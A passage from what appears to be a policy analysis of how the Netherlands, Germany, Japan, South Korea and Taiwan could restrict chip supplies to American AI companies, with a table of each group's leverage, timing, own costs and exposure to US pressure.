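If Taiwan and South Korea joined willingly, ASML could keep supplying their factories and would lose only its American sales, about €5 billion a year instead of €14 billion. But those two countries would then bear most of the group's losses, and they depend most on American protection. The table is the author's analysis and combines the rough cost estimates for each country. "How soon" means the time before American AI companies received noticeably fewer chips.

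| Group | What it could stop | How soon | Its own cost | Exposure to US pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands and Germany | New lithography machines, parts and servicing | A few months if servicing stops; nine months or more for new machines alone | At least €14 billion a year in ASML's sales, because the ban must cover Taiwan and South Korea | High: ASML needs American light sources, and both countries rely on American cloud services and NATO |
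| Netherlands, Germany and Japan | The same, plus photoresist, wafers and mask blanks | A few months for servicing; about six months for photoresist | The same, plus a few billion dollars in materials and some lost equipment sales | High: Japan also relies on American forces against China and North Korea |
| South Korea | Nearly 80% of high-bandwidth memory | Weeks to a few months | Up to $45 billion a year in SK Hynix's sales, and perhaps as much again in defence spending | Very high: American troops, and licences for Korean factories in China |
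| Taiwan | Nearly all advanced processors and their packaging | Weeks | About $90 billion a year, a tenth of GDP | Extreme: no other country could replace American help against China |
| All five | Nearly all new AI chips, with little chance of replacing them for years | Weeks | At least $140 billion a year, mostly Taiwan's | Extreme for Taiwan and very high for South Korea, though retaliating against all five would also cost the United States the most |
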